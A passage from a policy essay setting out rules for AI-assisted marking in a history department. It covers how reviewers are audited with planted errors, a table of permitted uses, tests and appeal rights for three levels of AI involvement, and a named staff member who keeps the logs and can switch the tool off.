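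Rules for reviewing AI marks work best when the institution can tell whether staff have followed them. "Staff must review all marks carefully" doesn't allow this, because nobody can tell how carefully someone reviewed a mark. If a department instead plants ten wrong marks each term and reviewers catch only three, it knows they are missing most of the planted errors. It could then give them fewer scripts or hide the AI's mark until they have written down their own. Counting how many marks reviewers change would take less work, but a reviewer who knew about the count could raise it by moving a few marks up or down by one.

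This doesn't fully answer the objection. The case for such rules rests on experiments with individual reviewers and a few public failures, not on comparisons of institutions with and without them. A university that adopts the rules should treat them as provisional too.

### A policy for three uses

The table sets out a policy for a history department. Another department could choose different thresholds. In all three cases, the tool receives the work, the question, the rubric and a random number for the student. It must pass a paired-prompt test for any other information before receiving it.

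| | Practice comments | Draft mark that a teacher confirms | Final mark from software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted for | Ungraded drafts, once the class has learned the idea | Work that two teachers rank in much the same order | Questions with a definite answer, never essays |
| Test before use | At most 3 faulty comments in 149 on weak answers | Tool differs from a teacher no more than a second teacher does | Same test as for draft marks, and someone works through the answer key independently |
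| Human check | Teacher reads a sample every two weeks | Teacher reads the work and notes a mark before seeing the tool's | Teacher reads every zero and a random sample |
| What students hear | AI wrote the comments and no one has checked them | AI suggested a mark, and the teacher read the work and decided | Software gave the mark, and a teacher will re-mark it on request |
| If a student disagrees | Ask the teacher in the next lesson | Another teacher marks the work without seeing the first mark | A teacher marks the work, and the student needs no reason |
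| Under the Commission's draft | Not high-risk if the results never affect grades | High-risk if the mark counts | High-risk if the mark counts |

The limit of three faulty comments is stricter than it may look. A tool that gets 5% of such comments wrong would pass only about 6% of the time, while one that gets 1% wrong would pass about 94% of the time. A tool with an error rate between these might pass or fail by luck, which is acceptable for practice work because the teacher keeps reading samples.

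The middle column saves the least time, since the teacher still reads everything and forms a view first. Some departments will sensibly decide that a draft mark saves too little time to be worth having, and will have teachers mark alone. A faster version, in which teachers only approve the AI's marks, would in practice belong in the last column, which the policy doesn't allow for essays.

Even on questions with definite answers, software can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, so any student has the right to have a person review their answer. If many students request a review of the same question, the department should re-mark it for the whole class.

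The policy should also name one member of staff to keep the logs, receive the supplier's notices and switch the tool off when necessary, without waiting for a committee. Permission for each use should expire every July. To renew it, that person must show the department the year's test results, the number of errors found and who found them. If students found most of the errors, the department should change the checks before renewing permission.
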